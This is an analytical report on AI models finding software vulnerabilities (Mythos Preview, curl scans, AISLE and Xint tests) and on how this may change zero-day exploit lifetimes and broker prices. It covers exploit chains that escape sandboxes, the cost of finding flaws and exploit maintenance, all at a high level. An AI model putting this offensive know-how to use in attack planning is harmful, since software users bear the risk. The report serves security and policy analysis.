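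Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but this claim covers OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. Both companies noted that the model could combine minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide what to fix. AWS said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped strengthen some of AWS's best-tested code, but didn't say how many bugs it had found.

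These organisations know their own software and can check what the model reports, so their accounts deserve some weight. But Epoch AI points out that they also received free credits and had agreed to take part in a publicised project. None of them has reported searching the same code with two models on the same budget.

### One confirmed flaw in curl

The data-transfer program curl, whose bug bounty closed in February, had a very different experience. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but curl's access was delayed for weeks. Eventually someone who already had the model scanned the code for the project. Stenberg (2026) describes the report he received on 6 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

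The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI's summary counts four false positives, which is slightly too harsh. The report also described about twenty other bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

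Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws to a higher or more advanced degree than earlier tools. Still, he considers AI tools in general significantly better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and expects any project that has not used them to find a great many flaws when it does.

Defenders of Mythos Preview reply that other AI tools had already searched curl. AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg agrees that the earliest tools had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI suggests that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

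The earlier searches help explain the short list, but they had not found every flaw. *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (Arghire, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of low or medium severity. One dated from March 2001. AISLE found that flaw and five others. In a comment under the essay on Mythos's capabilities, Fort says AISLE found them after curl had fixed what Mythos Preview reported. If he is right, Mythos Preview missed at least one flaw that had been in the code for 25 years.

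The October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, including a high-severity flaw, only the third that curl had published since 2021 (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. Some of these may be in code written after May, but it is hard to believe that most are.

Scoring Mythos Preview as one out of 81 would still be unfair, because the others came from many people using many tools over several months, while the model had one scan. In May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day (Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*). The essay on Mythos's capabilities also points out that curl does far less than a browser or an operating system, and so has fewer places to attack. The scan is decent evidence that the model was not far ahead of other tools on heavily searched code, but it is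 weak evidence about software that nobody has searched with AI.

The number of flaws is also a poor guide to danger. More than 30 billion devices use curl, but Arghire knew of no public reports of attackers successfully exploiting a curl flaw.

Anthropic scanned curl again in the autumn, through a service called OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives clearer results than the May scan because the service reported more vulnerabilities, 45 in all. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Overall, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have accepted a few more in the spring.

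### From candidates to patches

That difference matters when reading Anthropic's own public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (eWeek, 2026) preserve the dashboard's May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

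| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, counted before anyone checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all the candidates, because Anthropic sends the firms the findings that look most serious, not a random sample.

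"Confirmed" findings also include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms decide whether a finding is real, but maintainers may later decide that it is not worth calling a vulnerability, as curl's maintainers did with 36 of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner. Anthropic recommends the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

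The model's severity ratings also warrant caution. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical. The second sample is a better guide to the ratings' accuracy because it is much larger and includes only the ratings that matter most.

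Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The share could be low even if the reports are valid, because many were recent, Anthropic can miss a fix if the project publishes no advisory, and maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false. Anthropic also lowered its November total after finding that many reports were duplicates of each other.

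Critics complained early on that outsiders could not check these numbers. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. (Schneier advises AISLE, according to the essay on Mythos's capabilities.) VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, noted in June that the public list had stayed at 27 fixed vulnerabilities since its launch, although Anthropic claimed 88 advisories. It also found that the list omitted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce the model.

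Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The FreeBSD flaw is now on the list, and the company publishes details once the private disclosure period ends. For findings that are still secret, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint so outsiders can later confirm it did not alter the record. The scheme covers only open-source software, so outsiders cannot check most of the partner companies' 10,000 findings this way.

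### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

AISLE made the best-known argument that Mythos Preview was unnecessary. Fort took two flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. He extracted the relevant code, added some explanation of what it did, and asked eight cheaper models whether the code was vulnerable. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

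Fort said explicitly that he had not asked the models to search a whole program, but many people who cited the test ignored this. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. The OpenBSD prompt also gave a hint by telling the models to consider what happens when a certain counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw.

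False alarms make the difference between recognising a flaw and searching for one much larger, because someone given only the flawed function has no false reports about safe functions to check. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. The models reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the safe ones. Even if it caught all five flaws, its user would have to check more than 6,600 false reports. The false-alarm rate in ordinary code may be lower, because a repaired function closely resembles a flawed one.

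Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, ran a test closer to a real search. According to the essay on Mythos's capabilities, the company gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw in repeated trials, and most still failed when Semgrep named the function. The comparison was reasonable because Anthropic's agents had also worked on one file at a time. However, Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, so a few trials with an older model might miss a flaw that a thousand would catch.

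Other results favour AISLE. The company later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, using software that first narrowed the search, but it did not claim to have done the same for OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it.

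Those three flaws and the six in curl are stronger evidence than the test on isolated code, because AISLE had to find them in whole programs. They show that a good system can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but not that a small model can do so alone, since AISLE uses a range of models and a good deal of its own software. Fort also didn't test whether the cheaper models could build a working exploit. He only asked them to describe one, and he acknowledges that Mythos Preview may be far better than other models at building them, which fits its lead on ExploitBench.

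### The $50 bug

Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, in a search that took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, or nearly $20 per run on average. People often say that it found the flaw for about $50, which is misleading. That number comes from Carlini and colleagues, who report that the successful run cost less than $50 but add that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

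Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. If exactly one run in a thousand finds a flaw, someone who stops at the first success will pay for about 500 runs on average, or $10,000 at the price of the OpenBSD runs, and at worst for all thousand. That person would also have to know that the flaw was there. Someone searching a different operating system might spend $20,000 and find nothing comparable.

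The same $20,000 also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, they cost about $500 each, which is a fairer average than $50. The most critical flaw found in OpenBSD was the remote crash, so an attacker who wanted to take over the machine would have spent $20,000 without success. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Their best-known result was a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Neither sum includes the pay of the people who checked the results.

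The $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw can't be meaningfully compared with the $2.5 million that Zerodium once offered for an Android zero-click chain, because the two products are so different. The flaw lets an attacker stop a machine from working, but not read anything or run code, and Willison found that OpenBSD's list of corrections calls the patch a "reliability fix". Zerodium's figure was a maximum offer for secret, complete control of a phone, not what the chain cost to make. The ratio between the two figures is 50,000 to 1, or 125 to 1 using the full cost of the search, but neither ratio measures AI's effect on the cost of hacking.

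Mythos Preview has produced exploits closer to what brokers buy. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, and another exploit that gave full control of a FreeBSD server to someone with no account on it. The $50 figure is unrelated to either exploit. A useful comparison with broker prices would start from exploits like these and include the cost of every failed attempt.

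For Glasswing as a whole, the cost per flaw can only be estimated very roughly. If the partners had used all $100 million of credits to find their 10,000 serious flaws, each flaw would have cost $10,000 in computing. They had probably used much less by May, which would lower the figure, but including their engineers' time would raise it.

### From $350 to $4.24

More recently, the security vendor Xint reported in *The falling cost of a hack* that it had asked seven publicly available models to find a critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that was not in their training data. The best early model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it, while a later one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

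The early model spent $350 without finding the flaw, and nobody knows how much more it would have had to spend, or whether it would ever have succeeded. The 83-fold difference between $350 and $4.24 therefore doesn't measure a fall in the price of finding the flaw. Xint also reports that one model found the flaw for $43 in July and another found it for $4 in September. Because both models succeeded, these figures support a tenfold fall in two months for this one flaw.

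Hindsight affects this figure too. Xint knew that V8 contained the flaw, so its price excludes the cost of fruitless searches, which nearly wiped out GPT-5's profit on smart contracts. The headline also omits the success rate. If each attempt costs $4.24 and half succeed, a find costs about $8.50. If one in 20 succeeds, a find costs about $85. Failures may well cost more than successes, since an agent that finds nothing can keep searching for hours.

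A critical V8 flaw is much nearer to what brokers want than a crash in OpenBSD. But the $4.24 covers only finding the flaw, while Crowdfense's $1.5 million is for a full exploit chain against desktop Chrome. Xint sells automated security testing and benefits if customers believe that attacks are becoming cheap, but the fall between July and September is hard to dismiss. Even if only one attempt in ten worked, and failures cost no more than successes, finding this flaw would cost about $42.

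## What exploit sellers expect AI discovery to do to their market

If a few dollars of computing can find a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, anyone who holds a secret exploit for that flaw runs the risk that someone else may find it and report it. People in the exploit trade disagree about how this will affect their prices, and they argue mostly from experience and old data. The main studies of how long zero-days stay secret date from 2017, and there seems to be no public record of a sale in which AI changed the price.

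### The half-day argument

Margin Research is a small New York firm that works in offensive cybersecurity. In an essay for the firm, d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, proposes a new name for a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily. Strictly speaking, the exploit is still a zero-day, but a buyer has to assume that others will soon find the flaw, so she calls it a half-day. Her argument runs as follows:

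1. An exploit is valuable because the buyer believes that only he and the seller know about it, and the value lasts as long as the secret does.
2. AI models make it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, so the secret will probably be shorter.
3. Buyers therefore have to allow for exposure when they decide whether to buy. Previously they could wait until a CVE appeared.
4. Supply becomes erratic, and the market can swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

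She expects the effect to be strongest in the most popular software. Many of the best exploit researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on the products they know best, which tend to be the most widely used.

Selling exploits was already risky. According to d'Antoine, customers seldom say exactly what they want and cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it, while unsold exploits lose value over time. AI adds new risks. The customer may believe that its own models can produce everything it needs. The customer or a rival may already have the same exploit. A seller who used another company's AI tool to search for the flaw may also have revealed it in the process.

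Margin has a commercial interest in this argument. A firm in this business would benefit if customers decided faster and kept paying for exploits in popular software. D'Antoine urges quick decisions and says it would be foolish to treat half-days as worthless. Her argument shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, because she also concedes that one of her industry's main products is losing value, which sellers rarely volunteer.

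### How long zero-days lasted before AI

The usual baseline is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private research group they call BUSBY. They estimated that a flaw stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found it (95% interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stockpile. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw.

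If a stockpile lost a steady 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, but the 6.9-year average implies a loss of about 13% a year. The difference probably comes from how the two figures were calculated. The 5.7% is the median across many years, so a few years with heavy losses barely affect it. It also counts exploits that the survival estimate leaves out, such as those whose status was uncertain. The 5.7% figure may therefore understate the chance of losing a zero-day within a year, even for BUSBY's own exploits.

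The 6.9-year figure also overstates how long a purchased exploit keeps working. Ablon and Bogart left out 21 exploits that no longer worked on current software because its maker had rewritten the code for unrelated reasons. Sellers told them this was why most of their exploits stopped working. BUSBY had also bought nine exploits from outsiders, and seven of those became public after an average of only 1.4 years.

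Seven is a tiny sample, but another seller gave a similar figure at the time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, who put the average shelf life at about a year, with a range from one month to three years. Customers seem to have accepted this. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, and that it preferred exploits to stop working after 18 months so it could sell new ones.

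Before AI, exploits that people bought and sold probably lasted closer to one or two years than to seven. A fall from seven years to one would transform the market, but a fall from 18 months to 12 would be hard to distinguish from normal trading.

### Why another study found more collisions

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a much larger set of public records to count how often two parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. Their sample covers high- and critical-severity flaws, plus medium-severity ones in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

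| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first. After three months, the rate of repeat reports was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Ablon and Bogart put the 90-day rate below 1%.

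Differences between the samples explain much of this gap. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws that they could turn into working exploits, and more than half of those flaws were in closed-source software, which outsiders find harder to study. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had chosen to report, mostly in open-source products whose makers pay bounties. Many people were searching the same code for the same rewards, so they often found the same flaws. More people also find the easier flaws. In data that the bounty platform Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had repeat reports, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

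Herr and colleagues' method can miss collisions too. A second finder has little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so the method could detect only collisions that happened before the patch. Some software makers also keep poor records. In 2014 two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

Neither study measures how often a rival agency finds the same secret flaw and also keeps quiet about it. An intelligence agency might fear this kind of collision most, because a buyer would lose exclusivity without knowing it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out this gap in Ablon and Bogart's study, which measured how often secret flaws became public.

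Herr and colleagues counted a collision when two separate parties found a flaw with the same tool, because a widely available tool is also available to attackers. They did remove duplicates that Google's automated testing tool had created by finding the same flaw twice, which helped lower their original Chrome rate. The decision to count shared-tool collisions has become more important since 2017 because today's AI models are widely available tools. If thousands of people give the same model the same code, they may get many of the same flaws.

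### How much of the argument has evidence behind it?

There is good evidence that an exploit's value depends on secrecy in the best-paid part of the market. Brokers demand unreported flaws, and some buyers pay in instalments that end if the exploit stops working. But not every buyer needs secrecy. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites research from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, on how Chinese state hackers share exploits. An elite team uses an exploit first, and less skilled teams get it later, often after defenders have noticed it. In 2021, several Chinese groups began mass attacks through a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server within a day of the patch. Groups that work like this would lose less if flaws stayed secret for a shorter time.

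Some evidence suggests that AI causes more collisions, but it is thin. Ellis, who works for Bugcrowd, describes a 2025 case in which Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers were preparing to use. The attackers lost their exploit before they could use it. But Google's analysts had separately concluded that an attack was coming, so this may not have been a chance collision.

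Xint's test, in which the cost of finding one V8 flaw fell tenfold in two months, is closer to what d'Antoine fears. In May, public models still could not find the flaw, and only a few specialists could. If someone had bought an exploit for it then, any AI company's customer who thought to search V8 could later have found the same flaw.

Bounty data from 2025 do not yet show a jump in duplicate reports. About 23% of the AI company XBOW's reports that had received a verdict on HackerOne duplicated an earlier report. That is within the range Bugcrowd recorded in 2017, when nearly all finders were people, though the two measures are only roughly comparable.

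Google has concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover flaws, and monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026. As discovery increases, separate searchers should find the same flaws more often if they all search the same code, but not necessarily if models mostly search software that nobody had examined before. To find out which is happening, somebody would have to compare the new disclosures with a secret stockpile of flaws, the method Ablon and Bogart used.

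Some experienced exploit developers would dispute that heavy searching makes a surviving flaw more likely to be found. A former manager told Ablon and Bogart that the best sign a flaw would last a long time was that other researchers had already searched thoroughly for flaws of its type, and several researchers agreed. He gave the example of flaws in the code that displays fonts. If hundreds of people have looked for a flaw and missed it, it must be hard to find.

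Others in the same study drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. After attackers were known to have used font flaws, so many researchers began looking for them that some thought new ones were no longer worth exploiting. Such flaws were effectively half-days, years before capable AI. Which conclusion is right depends on whether the searchers keep improving. A flaw that has survived ten years of human searching may well survive an eleventh, but that record is little evidence that it will survive a new model that finds what older ones missed, as happened in Xint's test.

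An exploit also keeps working for some time after a collision. Ellis cites a median of about 15 days between the discovery of an attack and the patch, and notes that a maker who finds a flaw five days sooner may still need six weeks to get the fix to users. Some owners never install it. d'Antoine herself treats publicly known flaws that remain unpatched as an older kind of half-day, useful but riskier.

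There is much less evidence about how buyers are responding. A buyer who now pays less for a Chrome exploit because of AI has no reason to announce it. The claim that supply will become erratic is plausible for a reason similar to the one in the font example. A new model could lead many sellers to the same flaws at once, and a single round of patches could then make most of their stock worthless. But no broker publishes its stock, so outsiders would not see a glut or a shortage.

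### Which of the old figures should change

AI should shorten the life of a zero-day, raise the yearly collision rate and reduce the time it takes to make an exploit. Ellis thinks the lifetimes reported in 2017 almost certainly overstate how long a flaw lasts now. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a usable flaw took about a month on average, and the median time to build the exploit was 22 days. At a salary of $150,000 plus overheads, the labour for both steps came to about $30,000 per exploit, not counting failed searches.

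At the time, most exploits for government customers sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer, not to labour. On their figures, a model that did all the work for free would save the seller about $30,000, about a tenth of a $300,000 price. To push prices down much further, AI would have to make exploits less scarce or less useful.

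Sellers said exploits most often stop working because of code churn, when makers rewrite their software. AI may also speed up this rewriting, because makers use models to write and repair code. If so, exploits would stop working sooner even if nobody else had found the flaws behind them, and a collision study would not detect the change.

### Four forecasts

Ellis expects AI to lower prices at the cheaper end of the market, because models will find flaws in less carefully written software faster than its makers can fix them, leaving buyers with plenty to choose from. Demand could also fall if, as d'Antoine suggests, some customers come to believe they can make their own exploits.

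For the best-defended products, such as iPhones, Google's Pixel phones and Chrome, he expects the opposite. Their makers can use AI to remove easy flaws and add defences that block whole categories of attack. The remaining flaws take more skill to exploit, and the exploits take more work to maintain because each software update can break them. His example is a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. The market would then split into a few very expensive chains and many cheap tools, with little in between.

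The maintenance part of this forecast has some independent support. In a later report, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million. With exactly five weapons, that is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The wide range comes partly from uncertainty about how long the underlying flaws would last. Mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial control systems, so phone exploits need much more frequent checking.

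Ellis's evidence that experts will keep their lead on these products is weaker. He cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Elite security teams had built the three best systems. But the contest did not test what a novice could do with a ready-made agent, and agents have improved a great deal since.

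This forecast and d'Antoine's could both be right, although Ellis expects prices to rise for some of the popular products in which d'Antoine expects zero-days to lose value fastest. An exploit that will last three months is worth less to a buyer than one that will last three years, but the buyer may still have to pay more if only two sellers have a working one. Herr and colleagues had already written in 2017 that more rediscovery would shorten the time in which a flaw is valuable but might raise its price during that time, because such flaws would be scarcer.

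Another possibility is that buyers turn to n-days, which are flaws that already have patches. Ellis argues that most customers want access to a target and will use the cheapest way in, including n-days and stolen passwords. N-day exploits appear to cost very little to develop. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports a median cost of $25.42 for a downloadable model to develop an exploit from a patch. Anyday has a reason to understate the cost, since it sells to defenders who worry about such exploits, but even a hundred times that amount would be far below a broker's price.

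This forecast has the best support from attack records, because exploited n-days grew faster than zero-days in Google's 2026 count. But that count covers all attackers, not only those who might otherwise have bought from a broker. A spy agency can't use an n-day against a target who keeps his phone up to date, so a shift to n-days should reduce demand for firewall or office-software exploits more than demand for phone chains.

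James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, predicts that the leading cyber powers will gain little from models like Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that Russia, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and a few others have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost. Advanced criminal groups would save money and attack more targets. The main beneficiaries would be weaker states and criminals who could not previously find and exploit flaws for themselves.

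Lewis offers no data on what the leading powers could already do, and such data would be secret. His conclusion also leaves out their stockpiles of exploits. If d'Antoine is right, a state with hundreds of secret exploits could lose many of them as other people's models find the same flaws, so it might end up worse off even if its own models gave it nothing new. Lewis expects states to use newly found flaws to plant hidden code in their opponents' networks for later. That would be a sensible response to exploits having shorter lifespans, because the code could still provide access after the exploit stopped working.

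His forecast also implies, though he does not discuss it, that brokers could lose part of their market even as attacks increase. States without strong hacking agencies are likely customers for ready-made exploits, and models might let them build some of what they now buy.

### Have prices changed in 2026?

Public offers for exploits show no clear change in price. The broker Crowdfense had not changed its main prices by April 2026, but TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* dates Crowdfense's programme to 2024, so the programme's price list could not show a recent change.

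The newest evidence on the criminal market comes from the Russian security company BI.ZONE, which studied underground adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports the results on the Russian news site SecurityLab, in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the adverts, WordPress for 15%, and Fortinet and Linux for 7% each. Remote code execution was the most common type, at 34%. Some deals closed in less than six hours.

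Fast deals could mean that both sides expected the exploits to lose their value soon, but they could equally mean that the exploits were cheap or that the buyers were regular customers. Without a figure for earlier years, we can't tell whether deals have become faster. The adverts are also unreliable descriptions of the exploits. BI.ZONE's researchers had no independent confirmation that the exploits worked as claimed, and only a quarter of the sellers said theirs worked on current versions of the software. Some of the supposed zero-days may have been n-days or frauds.

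Prices in such adverts are only asking prices. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a May advert with a price of $80,000 for a claimed zero-day in Joomla, a system for running websites. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that developers and brokers often try to influence the market by exaggerating their prices to anyone who might publish them. Published prices could therefore stay high while actual sale prices fell.

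Payment in instalments makes a fall in sellers' earnings even harder to see. According to Ellis, the former broker Maor Shwartz said in 2019 that his sellers received their final payment only after three to six months. If exploits now stop working sooner, sellers may miss the later payments and earn less, even though the advertised and contract prices have not changed.

The evidence from 2026 consists of public offers and asking prices, which neither confirm nor rule out the half-day discount. A change in the prices buyers actually pay might become public only years later, through a court case or a leak, as happened with the sales from Trenchant.

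### A price that reacts to AI

Even a clear change in prices would create a problem for anyone using them to judge AI models. Suppose brokers pay $1 million for a certain kind of browser exploit, and a new model builds one. A tester might credit the model with $1 million of offensive ability. A year later, many sellers use similar models, exploits are plentiful, and the price has fallen to $100,000. A better model then builds five of them in the same test but scores only $500,000, half the first model's score.

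Scoring models by exploit prices can also overstate their skill. If phone makers use AI to fix the easy flaws and the price of a phone exploit chain doubles, a model that builds one will score twice as high. Part of that increase may be deserved, because the chain is harder to build, but the rest would reflect how few sellers remain.

Even if AI had clearly lowered exploit prices generally, nobody could tell how much each model contributed, because sellers, software makers and buyers all use several models. Bug bounties have a similar weakness, since programmes have cut or withdrawn rewards in response to AI-written reports.

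Buyers' expectations make exploit prices an even less reliable measure of AI ability. d'Antoine advises buyers to assume that an exploit in heavily searched software will have a short life, whether or not anyone else has found the flaw. If they follow that advice, prices could fall because of what buyers believe about AI, before the models have caused any extra collisions.

Older prices avoid this feedback. Peter Williams agreed to sell his first item from Trenchant for $240,000 in 2022, before any AI model could have affected its value. But buyers then could expect an exploit to stay secret for at least a year or so. As that expectation weakens, the 2022 price becomes a poorer guide to what an exploit is worth today.
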